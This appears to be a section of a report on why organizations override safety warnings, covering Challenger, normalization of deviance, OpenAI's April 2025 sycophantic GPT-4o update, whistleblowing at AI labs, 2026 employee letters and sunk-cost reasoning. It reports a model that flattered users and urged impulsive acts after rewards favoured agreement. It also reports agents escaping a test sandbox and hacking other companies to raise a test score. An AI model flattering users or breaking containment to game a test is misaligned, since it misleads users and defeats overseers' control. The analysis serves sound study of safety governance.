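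Vaughan at first thought that NASA's managers had knowingly broken the rules. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls picking the three most controversial apparent violations to study in depth and discovering in the thirteenth month that all three had complied with NASA's rules. She then reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, who had talked to many people the Commission never called.

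In these records, Vaughan found that engineers and managers had persuaded themselves to accept the damage one flight at a time. When they first found unexpected damage to an O-ring, they analysed it, concluded that a second ring would back up the first, and kept flying. That decision became the precedent for later ones. Some flights came back damaged, but the next few came back clean, which reassured them. A launch in January 1985, after three nights at around 20°F, produced the worst damage so far, but the engineers had no proof that cold was the cause and didn't expect such weather again. By mid-1985 the rings were eroding on every flight. The engineers had predicted this, so they took it as a sign that they understood the joint. The Thiokol engineers who protested in January 1986 had repeatedly recommended launching before then.

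This history also helps explain why Boisjoly's argument failed. NASA expected engineers to back a launch recommendation with quantitative analysis, and for years such analysis had supported flying. Boisjoly had photographs, a few test results and his judgement to set against it. Vaughan reports that some engineers favoured launching, and that all but two thought Thiokol's analysis was flawed and unlikely to convince managers. Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening he was trying to prove that the motor would fail and couldn't.

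### Which facts favour which explanation

The strongest evidence against groupthink, as Janis defined it, is that people spent two hours presenting their objections directly to the customer, with prepared charts. The silence at the end fits Janis's theory better, but Boisjoly told the Commission that he gave up because he had had his say and accepted management's right to decide. That is deference to rank rather than an effort to protect the group's harmony, which the argument had already damaged.

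Lund's reversal is the most likely example of groupthink, since it came within half an hour and under pressure from his peers, but there are other explanations. Mason recalled a technical reason, which was that O-rings had sealed in tests even with large pieces cut out of them. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers gave way "to accommodate a major customer".

Fear explains little about the engineers, who spoke up repeatedly. The Abilene paradox also explains little, because the opponents objected openly and Mulloy and Hardy apparently did want to launch. Boisjoly's testimony that nobody in the room at Thiokol ever made a positive case for launching does resemble Harvey's story about his family.

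A deliberate gamble is harder to rule out. Vaughan's best argument against it is that NASA had a second launch window that afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. NASA managers who secretly thought the morning unsafe could have waited a few hours. The argument isn't conclusive, because even 50°F was below Thiokol's limit, and waiting for the afternoon would have meant admitting that temperature mattered. It also doesn't apply to Thiokol's managers, who had to give NASA, their customer, an answer that night.

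The evidence for structural secrecy is much stronger. The launch director told the Commission that he would not have launched had he known what Thiokol's engineers thought. People often say this kind of thing after a disaster, but the records support him. Marshall had normalized O-ring erosion and no longer classed it as an anomaly, so it did not send Aldrich's office the anomaly reports that should have passed the warning up. The funding for new test hardware might also have alerted Aldrich, but it went directly between Marshall and headquarters.

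The Commission accused Marshall's managers of a tendency "to contain potentially serious problems" and settle them internally, while Vaughan maintains that they followed every rule. Mulloy argued that the O-rings were a matter for his own level and that the teleconference had resolved it. Aldrich testified that program requirements called for critical problems to be reported up to him. Both men could be describing the rules correctly if Mulloy sincerely thought the problem was no longer critical.

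In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book, Allinson objects that Vaughan treats the launch as a blip in NASA's routine and the administrators as simply following bureaucratic habit. He has a point, because individuals could still have changed the outcome that night. Hardy had said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so Kilminster could have stopped the launch by repeating his first recommendation against it. Vaughan's history explains why saying no had become so hard, but it doesn't show that Thiokol was bound to approve the launch.

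The Presidential Commission's own chapter on the history of the joint is closer to Vaughan's view than the quarrel suggests. The Commission wrote that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognize the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk. Vaughan saw the same growing acceptance of risk before the shuttle *Columbia*, struck by a piece of insulating foam, was lost in 2003. She recounts that a few days later the program manager held up a similar piece of foam and said of the hazard, "We were comfortable with it." The official report on *Columbia* can't serve as independent confirmation, because the investigators hired Vaughan and, according to her *NASA Revisited*, she wrote one of its chapters.

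Normalization and structural secrecy explain most of the *Challenger* record, and groupthink explains perhaps the last half hour. The case matters for NIST's proposal to put testers in a separate department. Thiokol was an entirely separate company, and Hardy had in effect given it a veto, but its managers gave up that veto because NASA was their customer.

### From NASA to AI developers

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's explanation to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It takes four mechanisms from earlier research on organizational failure, illustrates them with three disasters, and argues that all four now operate in AI companies.

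Their main example of production pressure is *Challenger*, where a slipping schedule shifted the burden of proof onto those who wanted to wait. They see the same shift in the race between AI companies and between the United States and China. *Challenger* also illustrates false assurance from past success. The equivalent in AI is to conclude that a model and its tests are both sound because the model passed and caused no catastrophe.

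The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 illustrates structural secrecy. Operators had long handled small faults with informal workarounds that they did not systematically report, and when a relief valve stuck open, they could not tell what the reactor was doing. In AI companies, safety teams, product teams and leaders work with different information and incentives, so a safety researcher's concern may never reach the people who decide on a release.

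The last mechanism is the weakening of independent oversight. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly forced their noses down. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work for the US aviation regulator, and the regulator's managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns. Barkett and colleagues see the same self-certification in AI companies, which write their own safety policies, run the tests and enforce the results.

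The argument is plausible, but it contains little direct evidence from inside AI companies. Barkett and colleagues cite four works for the claim that those who urge caution now carry the burden of proof. Three date from 2018 or earlier, so they can help explain why a race might have this effect, but they can't be evidence of a change in companies that hardly had products then. The concept is also hard to apply to AI. At NASA, deviance meant departing from the expectation that the O-rings would not erode. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no mature standard and that industry practice therefore becomes the baseline. To find deviance, an investigator would have to measure a company against its own earlier promises.

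Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the three disasters for their records, because intact organizations do not release the documents such a study needs. The cases therefore show how the mechanisms operate, but not "how often they end in failure". Companies with the same schedule pressure and cosy relations with their regulator may have run for decades without an accident, and nobody would have investigated them. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry examined, from oil and gas to healthcare. That makes them more likely to exist in AI too, but if they exist nearly everywhere, they can't by themselves explain which organizations fail.

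Barkett and colleagues also admit that their evidence, such as resignations by safety researchers and rewritten safety policies, may show companies learning under difficult conditions rather than drifting. AI developers also know far more about this danger than NASA or Boeing did, though it is hard to test whether awareness helps while the incentives stay the same. It is also often unclear whether odd behaviour by an AI model is a warning at all, whereas engineers can measure the erosion of an O-ring.

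To tell drift from learning, they propose collecting the successive versions of companies' safety policies, coding whether each change made them stricter or looser, and comparing the dates with outside events. Changes should follow new safety information if companies are learning, and competitors' moves if they are normalizing deviance. This would be well worth doing, and much of the material is public. It won't always give a clear answer, because a rival's new model is both a competitive threat and new information about what such models can do.

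### Safety culture as a component

*Unsafe at any AUC* warns against treating a better safety culture as one more part that AI companies can install. Drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, Kroll and colleagues argue that engineers tend to think of culture as something like an operating system, when it consists of the norms and power relations through which people decide what they may do. A culture can permit a junior engineer to halt a launch, but whether the halt holds depends on whether the organization has agreed beforehand to accept the loss or reopens the argument every time.

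Kroll and colleagues use Silicon Valley Bank as an example of "no bad news", their name for cultures in which people hide problems. The bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would hurt its bond holdings. The department then changed core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors withdrew their money, and it collapsed. Encouraging people to look harder would have done little good, because the risk staff had already found the problem.

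Kroll and colleagues take their positive example from the engineers who keep large online services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure a service may have in a given period, and once it has used up this "error budget", engineers can hold back new features. Executives can often override them, but the process is deliberately burdensome and includes a written review. This addresses the problem at Thiokol, where managers reopened a settled recommendation within minutes of hearing that the customer disliked it. It works partly because outages are easy to count and hurt the company itself. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues think the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

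Like Barkett and colleagues, they argue mostly from disasters, so their examples can't show how much any practice reduces risk. Their warning is still useful for choosing a remedy, because a measure that addresses one cause may do nothing about another. Real cases often involve several of the causes in the table below, as *Challenger* did.

| Explanation | What staff believe | What staff say | What deciders know | Remedy that fits |
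|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groupthink | Most come to share the group's view, and a few keep doubts | They agree, and doubters stay quiet to preserve agreement | Little about objections or alternatives | A leader who holds back a preference, and outside critics in the meeting |
| Fear of speaking | The system is flawed | They complain to each other but not to managers | Little, because nobody dares to tell them | Protection from retaliation, and confidential reporting |
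| Abilene paradox | The decision is wrong, but everyone else wants it | They support it | Their own doubts, but not that others share them | A secret ballot, or written opinions before discussion |
| Normalization of deviance | The departure from the norm is safe | They openly call the risk acceptable | That the departure exists, but not how dangerous it is | Limits fixed in advance, and new evidence of safety for each approval |
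| Structural secrecy | Those closest to the system see a problem | They report it through the usual channels | Little, because the report stops on the way | A direct line from testers to deciders |
| Deliberate acceptance of risk for gain | The risk is real | They may warn openly | The risk, more or less accurately | An outside power to block the release, or penalties larger than the gain |

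## How challenge has been discouraged or overruled in AI companies

AI companies rarely publish how they reached a deployment decision. OpenAI did so in May 2025, after it withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users. Some of OpenAI's own testers had been uneasy about the update before launch.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first short explanation of the problem. When one user jokingly proposed opening a café that served soggy cereal, the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. More seriously, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

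The fuller post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. This and several other changes had each looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

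Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, add details that OpenAI left out. Between them, the two accounts give this picture of what the company knew before the launch:

| Check | What it involves | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
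| Offline evaluations | Standard tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Tests mostly of what a malicious user could do with the model | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test | A small number of users get the new version, and the company compares their reactions | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |
| Hands-on testing ("vibe checks") | In-house experts on the model's behaviour talk to it at length | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
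| Sycophancy evaluation | A test of whether the model flatters | None in the release process |

The last row is surprising, since a rival company, Anthropic, had developed such a test in 2022.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who tried it liked it, and now says this was "the wrong call". The post-mortem uses "we" throughout and names no person or committee. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but they don't say who gave the final approval either.

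The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and users began complaining right away. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the restored one. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

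OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain updates early, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

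### A concern that the company heard and outweighed

The testers voiced their doubts, and the decision-makers heard them but gave them less weight than the other results. Groupthink in Janis's sense was therefore not the main cause, if it played any part. Nobody has published a record of the meeting, so a leader may have announced a preference early, or someone may have softened an objection. But both accounts agree that the decision-makers knew the testers were uneasy.

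OpenAI's account and its employees' accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both statements could be true if the testers discussed sycophancy among themselves and the decision-makers heard only that something felt off. Losing part of the warning in this way would be a small case of structural secrecy. Similarly, OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of the release process.

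Fear and the Abilene paradox don't explain much here, since the testers spoke up and no one has suggested that the deciders privately opposed the launch. Normalization of deviance may have played a part, although there is little evidence for it. The March version already flattered people, and a team that compares each version with the previous one will notice only the increase in flattery.

It is harder to rule out that OpenAI knowingly accepted risk for the sake of growth. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at the company, and the flattering version of ChatGPT improved them. OpenAI says it mistook users' approval for a sign of quality. A less charitable reading is that it wanted the extra usage. The people involved may not have seen much difference between the two, since the company's spokesperson told the reporters that people coming back "shows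 ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Someone who believes this will take a rise in usage as evidence that the product got better, and will think a tester who disagrees is disputing the data.

That put the testers in roughly Roger Boisjoly's position on the night before the *Challenger* launch. They had a judgement they couldn't quantify, and the case for going ahead came with numbers. But the numbers were not good evidence about this fault, because an A/B test measures what users like, and users like flattery. An A/B test is also poor at detecting harm to a small minority. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, without claiming that the chatbot had caused them. In a test of 10,000 people, about seven would be in that group, and even a disastrous effect on all seven would barely change the average.

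It's unclear whether OpenAI should have listened to the testers who found a GPT-4o update slightly off, because the company hasn't said how often testers said the same of updates that turned out fine. It had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in a year. The remark should have stopped the launch if testers had made it only once, but it carries little information if they make it about every update.

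The episode also bears on NIST's proposal. OpenAI already had testers whose job was to notice this kind of fault, and they did. But under the rules of the time, a failed safety evaluation could block a launch, while a tester's unease was only one factor in the decision. Moving the testers to another department would not have changed those rules. OpenAI's promise to let qualitative findings block a launch does address the problem, but the promise is self-imposed, and the company kept the incentive that had worked against the testers. In October 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, Turley warned all staff of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

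### The disputes of 2024 at OpenAI

A year before the sycophancy episode, the public argument about OpenAI was over whether its staff could warn anyone outside the company. In May 2024, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led the Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control AI systems more capable than all humans combined. Lawfare reported that Leike left explicitly in protest and that OpenAI then disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more departures, including cofounder John Schulman's.

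Leike complained about priorities. He evidently felt free to raise safety inside the company but thought it kept putting products first. Resignations like his inform the public, but they also make the remaining group more alike, because the people who leave are the ones who disagreed, so internal dissent can decline even if the company silences nobody.

Exit agreements were a more direct restraint on criticism. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), part of an index that grades AI companies on safety, records public disputes at OpenAI over two kinds of clause. Non-disparagement clauses bar people from criticizing a former employer, and clawback clauses let the company take back equity employees have earned. After years at a fast-growing company, an employee's equity can be worth more than all the salary they ever received.

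In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers called the company reckless but gave few details. The complaint is fair, but people bound by confidentiality would give few details whether or not they had seen something alarming, so the letter is weak evidence about what OpenAI was doing and better evidence about the agreements. A month later, insiders pointed out that the agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before taking a concern to a regulator. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to stop staff from going to regulators.

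All of these restraints fit fear better than groupthink as an explanation for staff silence. Staff who stay silent because of a contract haven't adopted the company's view, and they will talk as soon as the contract no longer binds them.

Much of this has since changed, at least on paper. OpenAI told critics in 2024 that it had taken steps to drop the clauses, and that October it became the first such company to publish its whistleblowing policy. OpenAI's revised *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) took effect in January 2026. It covers concerns about "the safety or societal impact of OpenAI's technology" as well as ordinary misconduct, forbids retaliation and allows anonymous reports. Other companies moved more slowly. In the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic said they had policies but had not published them. Anthropic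 later disclosed its policy.

Between summer and November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no new public case of whistleblowing or retaliation at OpenAI. That could mean that the internal channels work, or that nobody dares to use the external ones. OpenAI has since disbanded another team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven members to other teams and made their leader "chief futurist". The team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission, so disbanding it matters less for safety testing than disbanding Superalignment did.

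A reporting policy protects the person who reports, as whistleblower law does to some extent, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on the report. OpenAI would still have launched the GPT-4o update even if the testers who disliked it had had the best possible whistleblower protection.

### What practitioners say happens to their concerns

OpenAI is one unusually visible company. Two interview studies from 2023 cover a wider range of employers, though neither focuses on frontier developers.

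For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom were working or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who agreed refused to be recorded.

The interviewees mostly described product teams as friendly and helpful until a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money, and their superiors judged them on launches. One former engineer said no vice president would let an ethics team get in the way of a launch, because nobody at the top had a reason to. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after training the model, when any serious change would cause a delay.

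Metrics also made it harder to challenge decisions. A doctoral student who had interned at a large company described his task as proving that the company would lose more money by leaving a product alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong there. The GPT-4o testers faced much the same demand two years later. The company will launch on a rise in engagement alone, but anyone who wants to give up some engagement must show a definite harm that hasn't happened yet.

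Frequent reorganizations made all this worse, because ethics staff depended on personal relationships. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Those who got results were often good diplomats. One of them almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make "a better product". She was trying to get an objection through and had learned that those words would stop it. An investigator looking for Janis's symptoms might well mistake this for self-censorship, since she was hiding what she really thought.

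Ali and colleagues conclude that the risk of objecting falls on individuals. One man who had started the ethics work at his company quit because he expected to be the one telling a team to "pull the plug", without protection or the seniority to make that decision. Interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalized groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

The most groupthink-like remark in the study came from a director outside the ethics teams. He said he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that ethical issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticized his part of the company for racial bias several times. One interview isn't enough to tell whether he believed what he said or was being careful in front of a researcher.

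Software engineers in general report similar limits. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked people whether they had ever had ethical concerns about software they were told to work on. They recruited in summer 2022 through social media, programming forums and a developer meetup, received 115 responses and interviewed 21 respondents. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

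What happened to a concern depended heavily on how much of the business it called into question. When one engineer found a fault in safety software for construction cranes, his company investigated at once and traced it to a data entry error. Another engineer, at a payday lender, objected to payday lending itself. Raising that would have meant asking the founders to shut down the company, and he told the researchers, "It's not really a concern you can raise." Concerns about an intended feature or a whole product fell between these two cases. Engineers are relatively powerful employees, but money worries, immigration status, workplace culture and the company's incentives all limited what they could achieve.

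This scale also applies to AI companies. An engineer who finds that a model gives wrong answers in Portuguese has found a bug, and everyone will welcome the report. The flattering version of GPT-4o was closer to a feature, since users liked it and withdrawing it meant losing some usage. A researcher who thinks the company should train less capable models is in the same position as the payday engineer. A company can therefore have an excellent record of responding to concerns and still ignore the largest ones.

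Neither study can show how common these experiences are. People with a frustrating story have more reason to volunteer for an interview, and Widder and colleagues acknowledge that their self-selected sample can't show how often a concern occurs. But the people most afraid of their employers are probably among those who declined to be interviewed by Ali and colleagues. IT Brew (2026) reports that in a larger 2024 survey of 421 developers, over half regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. However, the survey covered software developers in general, and regretting a project doesn't mean having objected to it.

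There is much less evidence from inside the frontier developers. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal by campaigners for published whistleblowing policies, quotes one insider who didn't know the company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using the official channels, but thought dismissal unlikely. These remarks are believable, but campaigners chose them, so a proper survey would be far more useful. AIWI has designed one for staff at AI companies, with questions about barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns, and checks that respondents work where they claim to.

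### Perfectly aligned employees

Most of the cases so far involve people who voiced disagreement or wanted to, but Douglas Yeung of the research institute RAND argued in 2024 that the deeper danger is agreement. In *AI companies say safety is a priority. It's not*, published in the San Francisco Chronicle, he wrote that OpenAI's desire for employees to be "perfectly aligned" with its mission means "a lot of groupthink" in practice. He argued that people who share a purpose form a tribe, which becomes secretive, distrusts outsiders, and punishes or expels members who dissent.

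He therefore recommends that companies stop using non-disparagement clauses and actively encourage dissent, for example by paying people who report flaws and by giving someone in each team the job of devil's advocate. In the full essay, reprinted in UNDEF's *Inteligencia artificial y seguridad*, he also recommends military special forces as a model, because they value cohesion highly but still expect people of any rank to object.

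Yeung's examples don't support the diagnosis very well. They include the engineers who warned against launching *Challenger*, the signers of the OpenAI letter, a Microsoft engineer who tried to get an image generator withdrawn, and Frances Haugen, who revealed Facebook's internal research on teenagers. All of them dissented, which is evidence that their organizations did not have perfectly aligned staff. The trouble was how their managers responded. The special forces are an odd example too, because if very close-knit teams can dissent freely, cohesion isn't the problem. Most of the experiments on groupthink also found that cohesion wasn't the problem.

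Yeung may still be right in the narrower sense that employees who believe their company's success is good for the world have a reason, which bank employees lack, to forgive a hasty launch. Some people in AI safety have made similar criticisms of their own field. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on 17 interviews with experts in 2023 and early 2024, lists insularity and a lack of independent thought among the field's mistakes that interviewees mentioned most often. It is about a research community rather than any company, though, and the interviewees did not agree on what the mistakes were.

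The contrary argument is that a company can be irresponsible without any shared illusion, even if the individuals in it are responsible and most of them would vote against what it does. People who worry most about a technology may turn down the job, or take it and leave when they feel sidelined. Those who stay may each see only a small part of the work. Someone who refuses a task loses the job, and the company gives the task to somebody else. Many may also reason, perhaps correctly, that a more careless competitor would gain if their own company slowed down.

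An OpenAI employee's description of the company in an online discussion fits this better than it fits Yeung's tribe. The employee argued that no taboo is needed to explain why colleagues don't settle their disagreements about the dangers of AI, because for most people a job is just a job, and a company that grows so fast can't keep a single culture. Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly describe a company that hired thousands of people in a hurry, many from technology giants whose business is to keep users' attention.

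If Yeung is right, employees' private opinions should be close to the company's line, and a devil's advocate might lead them to question it. If the contrary argument is right, private doubts should be common but have little effect, and a devil's advocate would tell employees what they already think. Employees would instead need a rule that binds the whole company, or all the companies.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

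On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, all from people at companies that build frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. By early August, Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324.

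Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the letter's signers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down AI development, in case that ever becomes necessary.

Private doubts about AI are evidently common among the people who build it, and over a thousand of them have signed their names to those doubts. This is evidence against the idea that AI companies consist of true believers who can't imagine failure. It fits rather well with the view that employees have doubts but carry on anyway, since the signers kept working at companies that kept training larger models.

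It is unclear whether signing the letter was dissent, because the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company, in a statement reproduced in TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In it, OpenAI says it expects that the world will need to slow the pace of AI "at some point in the future", and offers to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman had already moved in that direction. He said that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and he later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

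Authentic dissent means voicing a sincere disagreement with someone. A researcher at Anthropic who signed a letter that the chief executive had also signed may have been sincere, but she wasn't contradicting anyone who could fire her. We can't tell from the list of names how many people would have signed if their employer had opposed the letter, or if the letter had asked their employer to stop a particular training run the next week. Some may have signed because colleagues and managers did, which would be closer to conformity.

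The letter could still make later dissent easier. A public list of more than a thousand worried colleagues makes an Abilene paradox less likely. An employee who objects to a launch can now quote the company's own endorsement. Management may have agreed because staff had been pressing the point internally for years, which would make the agreement a success for dissenters. The timing suggests that the break-in did more to persuade management, at least in Altman's case.

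Another letter from 2026 is a clearer example of dissent, because its signers opposed something their managers seemed about to do. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on its use of their AI systems. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company ruled out two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take the deal that Anthropic had turned down.

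Disagreement continued inside the companies whose leaders supported "Pacing the Frontier". In September, six weeks after Amodei signed, Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

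## Sunk-cost reasoning and when it is a mistake

Sunk-cost reasoning means treating a cost that can't be recovered as a reason to continue, apart from any effect it has on future costs and benefits. NIST hopes separate testers will counter both groupthink and the sunk-cost fallacy, which, unlike groupthink, a person can commit alone.

Sunk-cost reasoning is one possible cause of escalation of commitment, which means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Outsiders can observe escalation but usually have to guess at the reasoning behind it.

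### A $400 million model with a defect

Suppose a company has spent $400 million training a model when its testers find a serious defect. If the company releases the model as it is, it will earn $120 million and cause $150 million in expected harm (the cost of each possible harm times its probability, added up). If it first repairs the defect for $80 million, it will earn $130 million and cause $20 million in expected harm. If it scraps the model, it will earn nothing and cause no harm.

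| Option | Revenue | Expected harm | Repair cost | Net from now on | Net with the 400 charged to every option | Net with the 400 charged to scrapping alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release as it is | 120 | 150 | 0 | −30 | −430 | −30 |
| Repair, then release | 130 | 20 | 80 | +30 | −370 | +30 |
| Scrap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −400 | −400 |

The $400 million is gone whichever option the company picks, so it is not included in any of the three net values. Subtracting it from all three would lower them equally and leave their order from best to worst as repair, scrap, release. The mistake is to subtract it from the value of scrapping alone, which people do when they say "if we scrap it, we lose $400 million". Release then looks $370 million better than scrapping, when it is actually $30 million worse.

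Repair ranks first even in the last column, so this company could make the sunk-cost error and still choose correctly. The error matters when repair is not an option, perhaps because the engineers can't find the cause or the managers refuse to miss the launch date. It also matters if repair is expensive. Scrapping the model is better than repairing it once repair costs more than $110 million, but managers who count the $400 million as a cost of scrapping would pay up to $510 million for the repair.

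Sunk costs can also mislead a company into stopping too early. If a project has cost $400 million and will earn only $30 million more after paying for repairs, a manager might argue that it is a failure and should end. The project is a failure, but ending it now would give up the $30 million.

Some arguments sound like sunk-cost reasoning but are valid. If another company would pay $50 million for the training data, that much of the past spending was never sunk, and selling up becomes the best option. Past spending can also reduce the work that remains, so "We've come this far" is a good argument when it means that little work is left. A company starting from nothing would have to spend $480 million to get a repaired model, which would be a bad investment, but this company only has to spend $80 million.

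The table also includes harm to everyone, which a company may not consider. Suppose the company expects to pay for only $40 million of the $150 million in harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, while the public bears the rest. It then earns $80 million by releasing the model and about $45 million by repairing it, if it bears the same share of the harm in both cases. It would release the defective model without making a sunk-cost error.

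Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* describes a role-play in which participants acted as managers of a company selling a dangerous drug, Panalba. None of the 57 control groups was willing to take the drug off the market, and 79% took active steps to prevent its removal. When Armstrong described the decision in a questionnaire, 97% of respondents called it irresponsible. He attributes the groups' behavior to the role of manager, which participants apparently thought did not include responsibility for the people the drug would harm.

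### The classic experiments

Research on escalation began with *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), in which 240 business students acted as a manager making investment decisions. Staw varied whether the students were personally responsible for an earlier investment and whether it had gone well or badly. Those responsible for a failed investment put more new money into it than those whose earlier choice had succeeded.

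In a 1977 follow-up by Staw and Fox, 96 business students had $20 million to invest and learned that an earlier investment in one department had disappointed. Students who were told they had made that investment themselves gave the department an average of $12.97 million, while those who were told a former manager had made it gave $9.43 million. Everyone saw the same profit figures, and the earlier money was gone in both cases, so the difference measures the effect of responsibility rather than sunk cost.

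Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tried to isolate the effect of the amount paid. They randomly assigned the first 60 people who bought a season ticket at the Ohio University Theater to pay the full price of $15, $2 less or $7 less. They then counted how many tickets 54 of them used, leaving out six who had come as couples.

| Price paid | People | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
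|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

People who had paid full price went more often during the first half of the season, but in the second half the groups did not differ significantly. The design is clever because the buyers did not know they were in an experiment and chance alone decided who paid what. But the groups were small and the difference only just reached statistical significance. A discount of $2 also had as much effect as one of $7, which is strange because if the size of the sunk cost drives behaviour, the people who paid $8 should have gone less often than those who paid $13.

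The unfinished aircraft scenario produced a much larger effect. Students imagined being president of an airline company that had spent $10 million on developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling one that was also invisible to radar, much faster and far cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish their own plane. Other students read that an employee had proposed spending $1 million to develop such a plane from scratch when the same superior rival was already on sale. Only 10 of those 60 students agreed to the proposal.

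Arkes and Blumer worried that the second group might have expected a $1 million plane to be shoddy, so they repeated that version with a budget of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 people agreed to spend the money. When another pair of groups estimated the plane's chance of financial success, those who had already invested gave an average of 41% and the others 34%. People who have invested in a project may therefore continue partly because they have convinced themselves it will succeed, although Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism came before or after the decision.

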